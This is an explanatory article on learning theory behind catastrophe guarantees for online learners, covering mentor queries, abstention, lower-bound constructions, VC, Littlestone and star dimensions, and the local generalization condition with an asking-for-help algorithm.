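# Local generalization and smoothness assumptions behind finite catastrophe guarantees

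## What does a finite catastrophe guarantee promise, and why does it need assumptions?

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies agents that act while they learn, so every mistake counts. A catastrophe is an error that the agent cannot repair or make up for later. The harm need not be society-wide. If a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, for example, driving well for the next ten years would not make up for it. A catastrophe guarantee is a mathematical proof that a learning algorithm will cause no such errors, or only a limited number, over its whole run.

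Guarantees of this kind are rare, because most algorithms with proven performance learn by trying every option and keeping what works. That method is sound only where no single mistake is too harmful. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes this condition in some form. Some models give the agent's actions no lasting effect, others exclude irreversible actions, and others return the agent to the start after each attempt, or episode. A theory of catastrophe can't assume this condition, so it needs something else in its place.

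### The learning problem

An agent learns over T rounds, where T is called the horizon. In each round it observes a situation x and picks an action y from a finite list. The situations may come from chance or from an adversary, a worst-case opponent who chooses each one based on everything that has happened so far. Each pair of situation and action has a safety probability μ(x, y), which is the chance that the action causes no catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds is the product of these probabilities. This chance falls quickly as T grows. An agent with μ = 0.999 in every round survives 100 rounds with probability of about 0.90, but 5,000 rounds with probability below 0.01.

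In many models, the agent can query a mentor instead of acting on its own judgement. The mentor is a supervisor with a fixed policy (a rule that assigns an action to every situation) who shows what they would do in the present situation. The mentor need not be perfect. An agent that queried in every round would just copy the mentor, so Plaut, Zhu and Russell also require the share of rounds with queries to shrink towards zero as T grows.

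The other option is to abstain, which means taking a fallback action known to be harmless. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent with no mentor, which can only abstain or commit to a policy it already has. Abstaining always earns zero, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. An agent that abstains learns nothing about what committing would have earned. Other models give the learner more feedback. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023), the learner sees the correct answer even in rounds where it abstains.

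A deeper reason feedback is scarce is that an agent in the real world sees whether a catastrophe happened, but never how likely it was. A car that completes 100 trips without a crash could have no crash risk, or a risk of one in a hundred per trip, which would still produce 100 clean trips in a row about 37 percent of the time. Settling the question would take a crash. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the agent never observes μ and learns only from the mentor's answers. (They allow that an agent might notice some close calls, though not the exact probability.) As a useful side effect, one proof covers every μ that fits the assumptions, because the agent's behaviour cannot depend on μ.

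### Three promises, and a weaker one

The strictest promise is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no catastrophe happens in the entire run, where δ is a small failure chance fixed in advance. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, prove a result of this form for an agent that collects rewards over K episodes while keeping a safety cost under a limit τ. The agent follows a policy it knows to be strictly safe until it has enough data. It then considers only policies whose pessimistically estimated cost stays under the limit, and runs the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward.

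However, they guarantee that each policy's *expected* cost stays within τ, which must be above zero. Suppose the cost counts catastrophes and τ is 0.001 per episode. An agent could then stay within the limit in all of 1,000 episodes and still cause one catastrophe on average. Zero violation of a constraint means zero catastrophes only if the constraint allows none.

A second kind of promise caps the number of harmful events, however long the run. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple case. The agent faces a row of slot machines, some of which can cause damage, and it observes after each pull whether damage occurred. It drops a machine the first time that machine causes damage. Each dangerous machine can therefore do harm at most once, and the agent never discards a harmless one. A machine that causes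 damage with probability p per pull takes 1/p pulls on average to detect, so one that fails once in 50 pulls takes an average of 50.

This guarantee is useful when the damage is a broken part that can be replaced. When the damage cannot be repaired at all, even one event is too many, and Castellano and colleagues say that an agent without a model of its environment cannot avoid unsafe events in training. Liu and colleagues also prove a version that caps the total violation, for an agent that knows a strictly safe policy exists but does not know which one it is. They sum each policy's expected cost minus τ over all episodes, so unusually safe episodes offset unsafe ones, even though later safety cannot undo irreparable harm.

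The promise closest to the title of this subject compares the agent with its mentor. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's chance of getting through the run minus the agent's, both on the same situations:

R_T = ∏ μ(x_t, mentor's action) − ∏ μ(x_t, y_t)

If the mentor would survive with probability 0.99 and the agent with 0.97, the regret is 0.02. They ask for subconstant regret, meaning that the expected value of R_T tends to 0 as T grows, even in the worst case. (A variant adds up the differences in safety round by round.)

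The promise that the total shrinks as T grows applies across separate runs planned for different lengths. The designers set the agent's caution according to T, so an agent built for a longer run asks for help at a smaller degree of unfamiliarity. Within a single run, if the mentor is optimal, the round-by-round sum in the variant can never shrink, because no round subtracts from it. The strength of the promise also depends on how good the mentor is. If the mentor's own chance of survival tends to zero, any agent meets the promise, however reckless.

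Ordinary learning theory requires a much weaker guarantee, sublinear regret, which means the average loss per round must tend to zero. Total regret that grows like √T meets this requirement, so total damage can grow without limit. Liu and colleagues cite several earlier algorithms whose total constraint violation grows like √K. The table below uses invented but typical rates to show how much the two guarantees differ.

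| Promise | Run of 10,000 rounds | Run of 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe, with δ = 0.01 | 99% chance of none | 99% chance of none |
| At most a fixed number, here 5 | up to 5 | up to 5 |
| Subconstant: total excess over the mentor of 1/√T | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Sublinear: total excess over the mentor of √T | 100 | 1,000 |

### Heaven or Hell

Every useful promise requires assumptions. The standard demonstration is the "Heaven or Hell" problem, which Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) set out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2026. An agent faces a choice between two actions it has never tried. One leads to a state with high reward, the other to a state with low reward, and the agent can never leave either state.

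Suppose two worlds differ only in which action leads to Heaven and which leads to Hell. The agent has seen nothing yet, so it must pick action 1 with the same probability q in both. It ends up in Hell with probability 1 − q in one world and q in the other. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. If Heaven gives a reward of 1 per round and Hell gives 0, an agent in Hell falls T − 1 short of a mentor who went to Heaven, so the expected shortfall in the worse world is at least (T − 1)/2. Neither randomizing nor more computing power can lower this bound, because the agent gets evidence only after it chooses. The guarantee of at most one catastrophe holds trivially here, but it is useless because a single catastrophe loses all later reward.

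One could try to avoid this problem by scoring an agent only against the best it can still do from its current state, as some theorists do. An agent in Hell performs perfectly by that standard because all its remaining actions are equally bad. Plaut and colleagues therefore reject the standard for high-stakes uses.

Adding a harmless third action lets the agent avoid Hell for certain, but if it never tries anything else, it also gives up Heaven. Liaw and Plaut prove a version of this in their model. When every situation is far from the one where the agent knows its policy is good, committing could be beneficial or ruinous, the agent learns nothing by abstaining, and no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. The agent therefore needs information from outside its own trials, or an assumption that lets it infer the result of an untried action from something it already knows.

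### The terms in which theorists state the assumptions

Several of these assumptions rely on the distance between situations. The theorist represents each situation as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and measures the distance between two embeddings, usually in a straight line. If speed is the only number, driving at 50 km/h and driving at 53 km/h are 3 units apart.

A function f is *Lipschitz continuous* with constant L if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of situations x and x′, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. If crash risk changes by at most 0.01 for each km/h, then L = 0.01 and the risks at 50 and 53 km/h differ by at most 0.03. Plaut and his co-authors use a closely related condition, local generalization, which concerns what happens when the agent copies the mentor's action from a nearby situation.

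A *hypothesis class* is the set of rules the learner considers, such as all rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than *a* metres", with one rule for each value of *a*. The problem is *realizable* if the true rule belongs to the class. In this example, it is realizable if the mentor always brakes at 20 metres, but not if the mentor brakes earlier in the rain. Realizability does not imply that the mentor is safe, because a dangerous driver's rule can also belong to the class.

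The *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is one of two measures of how rich a class is. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The braking rules have VC dimension 1. For a single obstacle distance, some rule brakes and another does not, but no rule brakes for an obstacle at 30 metres and fails to brake for one at 10 metres. Rules that output yes inside an interval and no outside it have VC dimension 2, since they cannot produce yes, no, yes on three points in a row.

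The *Littlestone dimension* of a class of rules is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner when the true rule is in the class and the learner sees the correct answer after each guess. With eight possible braking thresholds, the adversary can present an obstacle at a distance that splits the remaining thresholds in half, wait for the learner's guess and declare it wrong. Repeating this leaves four thresholds, then two, then one, so the dimension is 3. In general, c thresholds give a dimension of log₂ c, rounded down (Daga and Ramu, 2026, *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*).

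If the threshold can be any real number between 0 and 1, the halving never ends. This class has a VC dimension of 1 and an infinite Littlestone dimension, and Goel and colleagues use it to show how much the two measures can differ. VC dimension governs the number of mistakes when situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, while Littlestone dimension governs the number of mistakes when an adversary picks the situations.

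*σ-smooth inputs* lie between those two cases. The adversary picks a probability distribution, and the next situation is drawn from it at random. In *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022), this distribution may give no region more than 1/σ times its share under the uniform distribution. With σ = 0.1, a region that makes up 1 percent of all situations can receive at most 10 percent of the probability. The halving trick no longer works under this limit, because the adversary cannot keep aiming at an ever narrower gap between thresholds. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) proves that, for classes of finite VC dimension, regret is then nearly as low as in learning from a fixed data set, even if the adversary reacts to earlier rounds.

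"Smooth" refers to two different assumptions here, and neither implies the other. σ-smoothness limits which situations turn up, while smooth risk, in the Lipschitz sense, limits how sharply risk can change between similar situations. Situations can arrive uniformly at random even if risk jumps from 0 to 1 at a single speed, and an adversary can choose every situation even if risk changes gradually everywhere.

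### The families of assumptions

Catastrophe guarantees rely on several kinds of assumptions. Some theorists assume that risk changes gradually with distance, so that evidence about one situation carries over to similar ones. Others bound the RKHS norm of the risk function, which measures how complicated the function is relative to a chosen notion of similarity. The agent may have access to a mentor whose policy is safe or nearly safe, or it may start with situations, actions or a whole policy that it already knows to be safe. Bayesian approaches assume that the agent's prior, its initial distribution of belief over possible worlds, gives the true world some probability. Many proofs also require the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of finite VC or Littlestone dimension. A single proof often combines several of these assumptions. For example, the 2024 guarantee of Plaut and colleagues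 uses a mentor, local generalization and a restricted policy class.

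## Why is a simple hypothesis class not enough?

Ordinary learning theory controls errors by limiting the set of rules that could be true. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of low VC or Littlestone dimension, a learner can soon copy the mentor almost perfectly. But there are two reasons this restriction does not give a catastrophe guarantee without an assumption about how risk behaves. A finite VC dimension does not limit the number of mistakes when an adversary picks the situations. A finite Littlestone dimension does limit it, but the limit is at least one for any class with more than one rule, and one mistake may be fatal.

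### Unlimited mistakes on threshold rules

The rules on [0, 1] that output "no" up to some threshold and "yes" beyond it have VC dimension 1, yet the adversary can keep halving the range of possible thresholds forever. After 20 rounds the learner has made 20 mistakes, and the remaining range is less than a millionth wide but still contains infinitely many thresholds that fit every answer. Guessing at random does not help much, because an adversary that picks each answer by a coin toss makes any learner wrong in half of the rounds on average.

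*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) represents such a strategy as a mistake tree. Each branching point is an input, its two branches are the two possible answers, and each leaf is a rule that fits all the answers on the path to it. The adversary starts at the top and always takes the branch the learner did not predict, so a full tree with d levels forces d mistakes. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree.

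If the Littlestone dimension d is finite, a learner can guarantee at most d mistakes. Littlestone's *standard optimal algorithm* keeps a list of the rules that fit all answers so far. When a new input arrives, it splits the list into the rules that output "yes" and those that output "no", and predicts the answer of the group with the higher Littlestone dimension. The two groups can't both have the same dimension k as the whole list, because joining their trees under the new input would then give the list a tree of depth k + 1. Each wrong prediction therefore lowers the list's dimension, so after d mistakes no further mistake is possible.

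Random or σ-smooth inputs also stop the halving. Like a finite Littlestone dimension, they make mistakes rare without bringing the number down to zero.

### One hidden dangerous input

Suppose an agent approves or blocks combinations of medicines. It will see 10,000 different combinations, once each, and exactly one of them is lethal. Blocking a harmless combination is also fatal, because the patient needs the drugs, so the agent can't safely block everything. The hypothesis class contains 10,000 rules, each blocking one combination and approving the rest.

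This class has Littlestone dimension 1, which makes it one of the easiest problems in online learning. A learner that approves everything until its first mistake then knows the lethal combination and never errs again. But that one mistake kills a patient, and the agent can avoid it only by asking the mentor about the lethal combination beforehand. If each of the 10,000 combinations is equally likely to be the lethal one and the agent makes 100 queries, it misses the lethal one with probability about 99 percent. To cut that to 1 percent, it would need 9,900 queries. In general, g queries among T different inputs miss the dangerous one with probability 1 − g/T, which tends to 1 as T grows whenever g is sublinear in T.

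*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies learners that may answer "I don't know" as well as make mistakes, and uses this kind of class as its opening example. If the inputs are strings of n bits, a learner allowed one mistake never has to say "I don't know", while a learner allowed none may have to say it 2^n − 1 times.

The same is true of other simple classes, such as conjunctions, which are rules like "approve only if conditions A, C and F all hold". With n yes-or-no conditions, a learner that guesses "no" whenever it is uncertain makes at most n + 1 mistakes. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, note that a learner that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" a number of times that grows like 2^(n/2). With 40 conditions, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the second may have to say "I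 don't know" on the order of a million times.

### The interval theorem

The medicine example relies on a sequence in which no input ever returns. Plaut and colleagues prove that random inputs don't give the agent a chance to learn where the danger is either, even though they visit every region repeatedly.

In their construction, each situation is a number drawn uniformly and independently from [0, 1]. The mentor takes action 1 inside some interval and action 0 outside it. This class has VC dimension 2, which makes the setting one of the easiest in learning theory. The safety probability is 1 if the agent's action matches the mentor's and 0 otherwise, so every mismatch causes a catastrophe and the mentor is perfectly safe. By the theorem, the worst-case expected regret of any algorithm with a sublinear number of queries tends to 1 as T grows, which means that in the worst case the agent is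 almost certain to cause a catastrophe during a long run.

The proof makes the dangerous region small enough that the agent's queries are likely to miss it, but large enough that some inputs are likely to fall in it. Let g be the most queries the agent makes in T rounds. The proof divides [0, 1] into f = √((g + 1)T) equal cells. For long runs, f is far larger than g and far smaller than T. The proof then picks one cell at random and has the mentor take action 1 only there. This policy belongs to the class because a cell is an interval.

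Each query shows the agent only whether the queried cell is the hidden one, so with g queries it fails to find the hidden cell with probability at least 1 − g/f. But the hidden cell receives T/f inputs on average, and the probability that it receives none is (1 − 1/f)^T, which tends to 0.

Whenever an input lands in a cell that the agent has never asked about, the agent has to pick an action. If it takes action 0 in all such cells, it errs as soon as the hidden cell comes up. If it takes action 1 in one of them, it is right only if that cell happens to be the hidden one, which has probability of at most 1/(f − g). Combining these steps gives

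P(fatal error) ≥ (1 − 1/(f − g)) · (1 − g/f − (1 − 1/f)^T)

and the right-hand side tends to 1. (Plaut and colleagues use a looser estimate for the last term, with the same limit. They also show that it makes no difference whether the limit on queries holds in every run or only on average.)

With a million rounds and 1,000 queries, there are about 31,600 cells. The hidden cell receives about 32 inputs, and the agent has about a 97 percent chance of making a fatal error. With 10^12 rounds and a million queries, that chance rises to 99.9 percent, so the larger query budget does not offset the longer run.

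An agent that never asked for help and always took action 0 would be wrong in about 32 of the million rounds, an error rate of 0.003 percent. This is a success by the standards of ordinary learning theory, which is why the VC dimension looks so reassuring here. The VC dimension governs how often a learner errs, but a catastrophe guarantee also depends on how much harm each error does.

The construction relies on risk that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edges of the hidden cell. Local generalization rules this out because two situations on opposite sides of an edge can be arbitrarily close. Plaut and colleagues take the theorem as evidence that a simple class is not enough without another assumption. Smooth risk with no restriction on the class is not enough either.

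### Thresholds with random inputs

The theorem is compatible with safe learning in some simple classes, even when mismatches are fatal. For example, if the inputs are still uniformly random but the mentor's policy is a threshold rule, the agent can complete a million rounds without a mistake and ask for help only a few dozen times.

The agent tracks two numbers, the largest input known to require action 0 and the smallest input known to require action 1. The threshold lies somewhere between them. If a new input falls inside this gap, the agent queries. If it falls outside, every threshold that is still possible gives the same action, so the agent can take that action without error.

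A symmetry argument bounds the expected number of queries. The input in round t falls inside the gap only if, among the first t inputs, it is the closest to the threshold on the left or the closest on the right. At most two of the t inputs meet this condition. Because the inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution, whatever it is, each is equally likely to have come last, so the probability of a query in round t is at most 2/t. Summing over T rounds gives a bound of about 2 ln T expected queries, or about 28 for a million rounds.

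The result needs both of its conditions. An adversary that keeps presenting the midpoint of the gap makes the agent query in every round. If the mentor's policy is only approximately a threshold, the agent will be certain of an answer that may be wrong.

Intervals differ from thresholds because an agent that has only seen action 0 can rule out almost nothing. A short interval could lie between any two of the inputs it has asked about. Once it has seen one input that calls for action 1, it has two threshold problems left, one for each end of the interval, which together take at most about 4 ln T further queries. The harder part is finding that first input, which takes 1/w rounds on average if the mentor's interval has width w. For w = 0.01 and a million rounds, the expected total is below 160 queries, again with no mistakes.

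This qualifies the interval theorem, whose dangerous cell shrinks as the run gets longer. A guarantee that holds for all intervals at once has to cover cells of every size. An agent that queries whenever it is uncertain stays safe at any width, but its designers can promise that it will ask rarely only if they know a minimum width. A minimum width is an assumption about how danger is spread over the world, and it does not change the VC dimension, which is still 2 for intervals at least 0.01 wide. The assumption may be hard to defend, since rare but recurring dangers are a large part of what a catastrophe guarantee is meant to cover.

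### Measuring the cost of never guessing

The strategy in the threshold example works for any class. The *disagreement region* is the set of inputs on which at least two of the remaining rules differ. An agent that queries inside this region and acts outside it makes no mistakes, provided the mentor's policy belongs to the class. When no mistakes are allowed, Zhang and Chaudhuri's optimal algorithm for adversarial inputs reduces to this strategy. How practical the strategy is depends on how quickly the region shrinks.

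For random inputs, the answer depends on the *star number*, which Hanneke and Yang (2014) introduced in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*. It is the largest number s for which there are s inputs and a central rule in the class such that, for each input, another rule in the class differs from the central rule on that input but agrees with it on the other s − 1. Thresholds have a star number of 2, because moving a threshold can change the answer for the nearest input on either side, but cannot change the answer for a more distant input without also changing it for the nearer one. Intervals have an infinite star number, because the central rule can output "no" on all of the chosen inputs, however many there are, and for each input there is a tiny interval that contains only that one.

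The symmetry argument for thresholds also applies here. Among the first t inputs, consider those that would have been in the disagreement region had they come last. For each of these, some rule differs from the mentor on that input and matches the mentor on all the others, so together they form a star around the mentor's policy. There are at most s of them, so the probability of a query in round t is at most s/t, and the expected number of queries over T rounds is at most about s · ln T. A finite star number therefore gives a learner that makes no mistakes and rarely asks, with no assumption about the smoothness of risk.

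| Class | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | Star number | Queries needed for zero mistakes, random inputs | Same, adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on [0, 1] | 1 | infinite | 2 | about 2 ln T | every round |
| Intervals on [0, 1] | 2 | infinite | infinite | every round, at worst | every round |
| One dangerous input among N | 1 | 1 | N − 1 | up to N − 1 | N − 1 |

Neither standard dimension predicts the last two columns. Hanneke and Yang developed the star number for active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples a human labels. They show that it largely determines the number of labels needed when noise is low, and that almost all earlier measures in that field equal it in the worst case.

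Few useful classes resemble thresholds. Hanneke and Yang recount an earlier finding that, for most of the classes that interest learning theorists, choosing which examples to label is hardly better in the worst case than labelling random ones. Even rules that split a plane with a straight line have an infinite star number, although their VC dimension is only 3. However many inputs lie on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest.

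Li, Littman and Walsh study "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, in which an adversary selects the inputs. For each input, the learner must either give an answer within ε of the truth or say "I don't know" and receive the answer. A run fails if any answer is inaccurate, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. There must also be a limit on how many times the learner says "I don't know", however long the run. These requirements are close to those of a catastrophe guarantee, with "I don't know" in place of a query.

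For a finite class of rules and noise-free answers, Li and colleagues show that the learner has to say "I don't know" at most one time fewer than the number of rules, because each "I don't know" eliminates at least one rule. In one of their examples, a regular at a bar starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner has to predict whether a given group will fight without knowing who these two are. With 20 regulars there are about a million possible groups but only 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner has to say "I don't know" at most 379 times.

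Some infinite classes are also learnable in this sense. If a cost is a weighted sum of d known features and the learner sees the exact costs it asks about, it can compute any new cost whose features are a linear combination of those it has already seen, so it needs to say "I don't know" at most d times, even against an adversary. (Bounding a function's norm can also make an infinite class manageable.) Linear functions are easy because each answer fixes the values at many other inputs. In the medicine example, approval of one combination reveals almost nothing about the next.

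### What one permitted mistake is worth

Sayedi and colleagues calculate how the number of "I don't know" answers falls when the learner may make k mistakes. For a class of H rules, their algorithm gives that answer at most (k + 1) · H^(1/(k+1)) times.

The case k = 1, where the learner may make one mistake, shows how this works. For each input, the learner counts how many of the remaining rules output "yes" and how many output "no". If the minority has at least √H members, the learner says "I don't know" and is told the answer, which eliminates at least √H rules. This can happen at most √H times. If the minority is smaller, the learner goes with the majority. If that is the one mistake, fewer than √H rules remain, and the learner can eliminate them one at a time without guessing again. In total, the learner says "I don't know" at most 2√H times, and a refinement lowers this bound to √(2H).

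With 10,000 rules, a learner that may make no mistakes can need to say "I don't know" 9,999 times. With one permitted mistake it needs about 141, with two about 65, and with three 40. Sayedi and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which one can drop an egg without breaking it. A person with one egg has to try every floor in turn, while a person with a spare can skip many floors at a time. The first permitted mistake saves far more than any later one, but a learner facing catastrophe cannot make even one.

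Zhang and Chaudhuri extend the mistake tree to define an extended Littlestone dimension for every hypothesis class. It is exactly the number of rounds in which an adversary can force the best deterministic learner to abstain or make a mistake, when the learner is allowed at most k mistakes. For a class of four thresholds, the ordinary Littlestone dimension is 2, but the extended dimension is 3 when no mistakes are allowed.

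They also consider the case where the true labels differ from the best rule in the class on up to l inputs. For some finite classes, any learner that abstains only a finite number of times must then make at least l mistakes. If the mentor departs from a simple rule on just one input (l = 1), the agent can make a fatal error, however cautiously it has narrowed down the class. Learning with zero mistakes therefore requires the class to contain the mentor's exact policy, whereas ordinary learning can tolerate a close approximation.

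### Mistakes against wrongful abstentions

Most real sequences are neither fully random nor fully adversarial. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues proposed a model in between. Two papers from 2026 show what a learner can achieve in this model when it does not know how ordinary inputs are distributed.

In each round, the learner receives an input and either predicts the answer or abstains. In clean rounds, the input is a fresh draw from a fixed distribution. In the other rounds, an adversary injects any input it chooses, and there is no limit on how often it can do this. The correct answers always follow one rule from the class. The learner does not know which rounds are clean, but it sees the correct answer after every round, even if it abstained. Mistakes count against the learner in every round, but abstentions count only in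 clean ones.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, prove that a low VC dimension does not allow a learner to keep both numbers small. There is a class of VC dimension 1 such that, for every T, every learner and every α between 0 and 1, some adversary causes either at least T^α/32 expected mistakes or at least T^(1−α)/2 expected wrongful abstentions. The adversary can be an *oblivious* one, which fixes the injected inputs and their positions before the run and never reacts to the learner. For a million rounds, the learner has to reach at least one of the two numbers in each row:

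| α | Expected mistakes | Expected wrongful abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 500,000 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 15,800 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 500 |
| 0.75 | 990 | 16 |

The top row matters most for catastrophe. To keep expected mistakes below 0.03, a learner must, against some adversary, abstain wrongly in half of all rounds. The result is stronger because the learner faces this tradeoff even though it is shown every correct answer.

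*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains the difficulty with a tree in which every node has b children. The true rule outputs "yes" along one hidden path from the root to a leaf and "no" everywhere else. At each level, the learner sees children of the previous node on the path, and exactly one of that node's children continues the path. Until that child appears, it could be any of those not yet seen, so a prediction about a new child is wrong with probability at least 1/b. Each level therefore repeats the problem of the hidden dangerous input. One level, chosen at random, contains the clean inputs, and the adversary injects the rest. The learner can't tell which level is clean, so it risks mistakes on every level if it predicts, and it abstains throughout the clean level if it abstains on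 every new child.

Some classes of VC dimension 1 avoid this problem. With thresholds, the learner can abstain inside the gap and predict outside it. Injected inputs come with correct answers, so they can only narrow the gap, and the earlier argument still gives no mistakes and about 2 ln T wrongful abstentions. The tree rules lack this advantage because their star number grows with b.

For classes of higher VC dimension, Yu and Blanchard's algorithm had an error bound well above their lower bound. Blanchard and colleagues close this gap for oblivious adversaries. They achieve on the order of T^α mistakes and d · T^(1−α) wrongful abstentions for any class of VC dimension d, and they prove that no learner can do better for all such classes by more than a constant factor. When the two kinds of error count equally, the best total is on the order of √(dT). If the learner doesn't see the answer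 after abstaining, the upper bounds change only by constant factors. Against adversaries that react to the learner, their guarantees cover only classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers.

Blanchard and colleagues' motivating example is a processor that guesses which branch a program will take. A wrong guess wastes some computing time, so a few dozen mistakes in a million rounds are an excellent result. The same number is much worse when each mistake is irreparable. Even for a learner that knows the distribution of clean inputs, they prove only a bound of d · ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes and 2T/β expected wrongful abstentions over T rounds, where the designer chooses β. With d = 1, a million rounds and β = T, this allows up to 48 mistakes and two wrongful abstentions. To bring the bound on mistakes below one, the designer has to set β below 1/3. The bound on abstentions then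 exceeds 6T, which is uninformative because the learner can abstain at most T times.

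## What do smooth risk and a safe mentor guarantee together?

Plaut and colleagues build their guarantee on the fact that an agent can tolerate mistakes if each one adds very little risk. A simple policy class keeps the number of mistakes low, and smooth risk limits how much risk each one adds, so the total risk from mistakes shrinks towards zero as the planned run gets longer. The guarantee fails if either condition is missing. It also requires a mentor who is consistent as well as safe.

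### Local generalization

Let m(x) be the action that the mentor takes in situation x. A problem satisfies local generalization with constant L if, for every pair of situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

On the left, μ(x, m(x)) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in situation x with the action the mentor would take in x, and μ(x, m(x′)) is the chance in x with the action the mentor would take in x′. The difference between them is how much copying the mentor's action from x′ reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe in x. This reduction is at most L times the distance between x and x′.

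Suppose a driving instructor brakes for an amber light when the car is 40 metres from the junction, and L is 0.001 per metre. If an agent copies this and brakes at 43 metres, its probability of avoiding a crash is at most 0.003 lower than the instructor's would be at 43 metres.

The condition matters most where the mentor switches actions. If the instructor brakes at 40 metres but drives on at 39.9, the condition allows the two actions to differ in safety by at most 0.0001 at either distance. The condition holds automatically where the mentor always takes the same action, even if the danger rises abruptly. An agent that copies the mentor there is exactly as safe as the mentor.

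Local generalization is therefore different from Lipschitz risk, which limits how much the safety of one fixed action changes between situations. Plaut and colleagues show that Lipschitz risk implies local generalization if the mentor is optimal, meaning that no action is ever safer than the mentor's. The constant doubles from L to 2L. With d for the distance between x and x′, the proof is

μ(x, m(x′)) ≥ μ(x′, m(x′)) − Ld ≥ μ(x′, m(x)) − Ld ≥ μ(x, m(x)) − 2Ld

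If the agent in x copies m(x′), the action the mentor chose in x′, its choice can be less safe than the mentor's choice m(x) by at most 2Ld. The safety of m(x′) differs by at most Ld between x and x′, and so does the safety of m(x). In x′, m(x′) is at least as safe as m(x), because the mentor is optimal. In the driving example, if the safety of braking and of driving on each changes by at most 0.001 per metre, an action copied from 3 metres away is at most 0.006 less safe than the mentor's choice.

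The proof fails if the mentor isn't optimal. Suppose action 0 is safe with probability 1 in every situation and action 1 with probability 0.9. Each action's risk is smooth because it never changes with the situation. But if the mentor takes action 0 below some threshold and action 1 above it, two situations on opposite sides of the threshold can be arbitrarily close while the mentor's actions in them differ in safety probability by 0.1. With a suboptimal mentor, one therefore has to assume local generalization directly.

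The agent only needs to measure how far the present situation is from those it has already asked about, and does not need to know L. It is harder to determine which embedding makes the condition true, since risk that is smooth in one representation can change abruptly in another.

### Smooth risk with an unrestricted mentor

If the mentor's policy can be anything, local generalization does not protect an agent that rarely asks for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent either asks for help in a fixed share of all rounds or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in a long run. This holds even if the situations are uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows L and the full list of situations in advance.

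The construction divides [0, 1] into f equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides whether action 0 or action 1 is correct there. The correct action is perfectly safe. The wrong action is also perfectly safe at the edges of the section, but its risk rises with slope L towards the middle, where it reaches L/(2f). Because both actions are safe at every edge, the correct action can change from one section to the next without a jump in risk. A query in one section therefore gives no information about which action is correct in the others.

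With L = 1, a million rounds and 100 queries, the proof sets f to the square root of queries times rounds, which gives 10,000 sections. The queries reach at most 1 percent of them, so the agent has to guess almost everywhere and guesses wrong in about 500,000 rounds. A wrong guess carries a catastrophe risk of 0.00005 in the middle of a section and 0.000025 on average. These risks add up to 12.5, so the agent's chance of surviving is about e^(−12.5), or one in 270,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

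This result is harder to prove than the interval theorem, where every mistake is fatal, because no single mistake here is serious. The number of sections has to depend on the number of rounds, T. With T sections, even an agent that was wrong every time would lose at most 1/(2T) per round and survive with probability about 0.61. With only a few sections, the agent could ask the mentor about all of them.

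Allowing more queries does not help much. Suppose the agent queries in 1 percent of the million rounds, or 10,000 times, and the world has 20,000 sections. At least half of the sections remain unqueried, so the agent guesses wrong in about 250,000 rounds. Each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 0.0000125, so the agent's chance of surviving all million rounds is about 4 percent.

The mentor's policy in this construction can switch thousands of times, and its class has VC dimension f, which grows without limit as runs get longer. In the interval theorem, by contrast, the class is very simple but the risk jumps. Adding local generalization to the interval example removes almost all of the danger. With a million rounds and 1,000 queries, the hidden cell was about 1/31,600 wide and received about 32 inputs. Every point in it is within half a cell's width of a point where the mentor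 takes action 0. With L = 1, an agent that always takes action 0 therefore loses at most 0.000016 per input, or about 0.0005 over the whole run, whereas without local generalization it faced almost certain catastrophe.

### Asking when no similar answer exists

The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues starts from an ordinary online learner, one that works well when no mistake is too costly. It adds a test that decides when the agent may act on the learner's proposal. The agent keeps a memory of situations in which it asked for help, together with the mentor's answers. Each round goes as follows:

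1. The agent observes the situation x, and the learner proposes an action y.
2. The agent searches its memory for the situation closest to x in which the mentor took that same action y.
3. If this situation is more than ε away, or if there is none, the agent queries the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and adds x and the answer to its memory.
4. Otherwise the agent takes y.

The agent also queries at random, with probability k/T in each round, to train the learner. The designer chooses the expected number of these queries, k, and the familiarity limit, ε.

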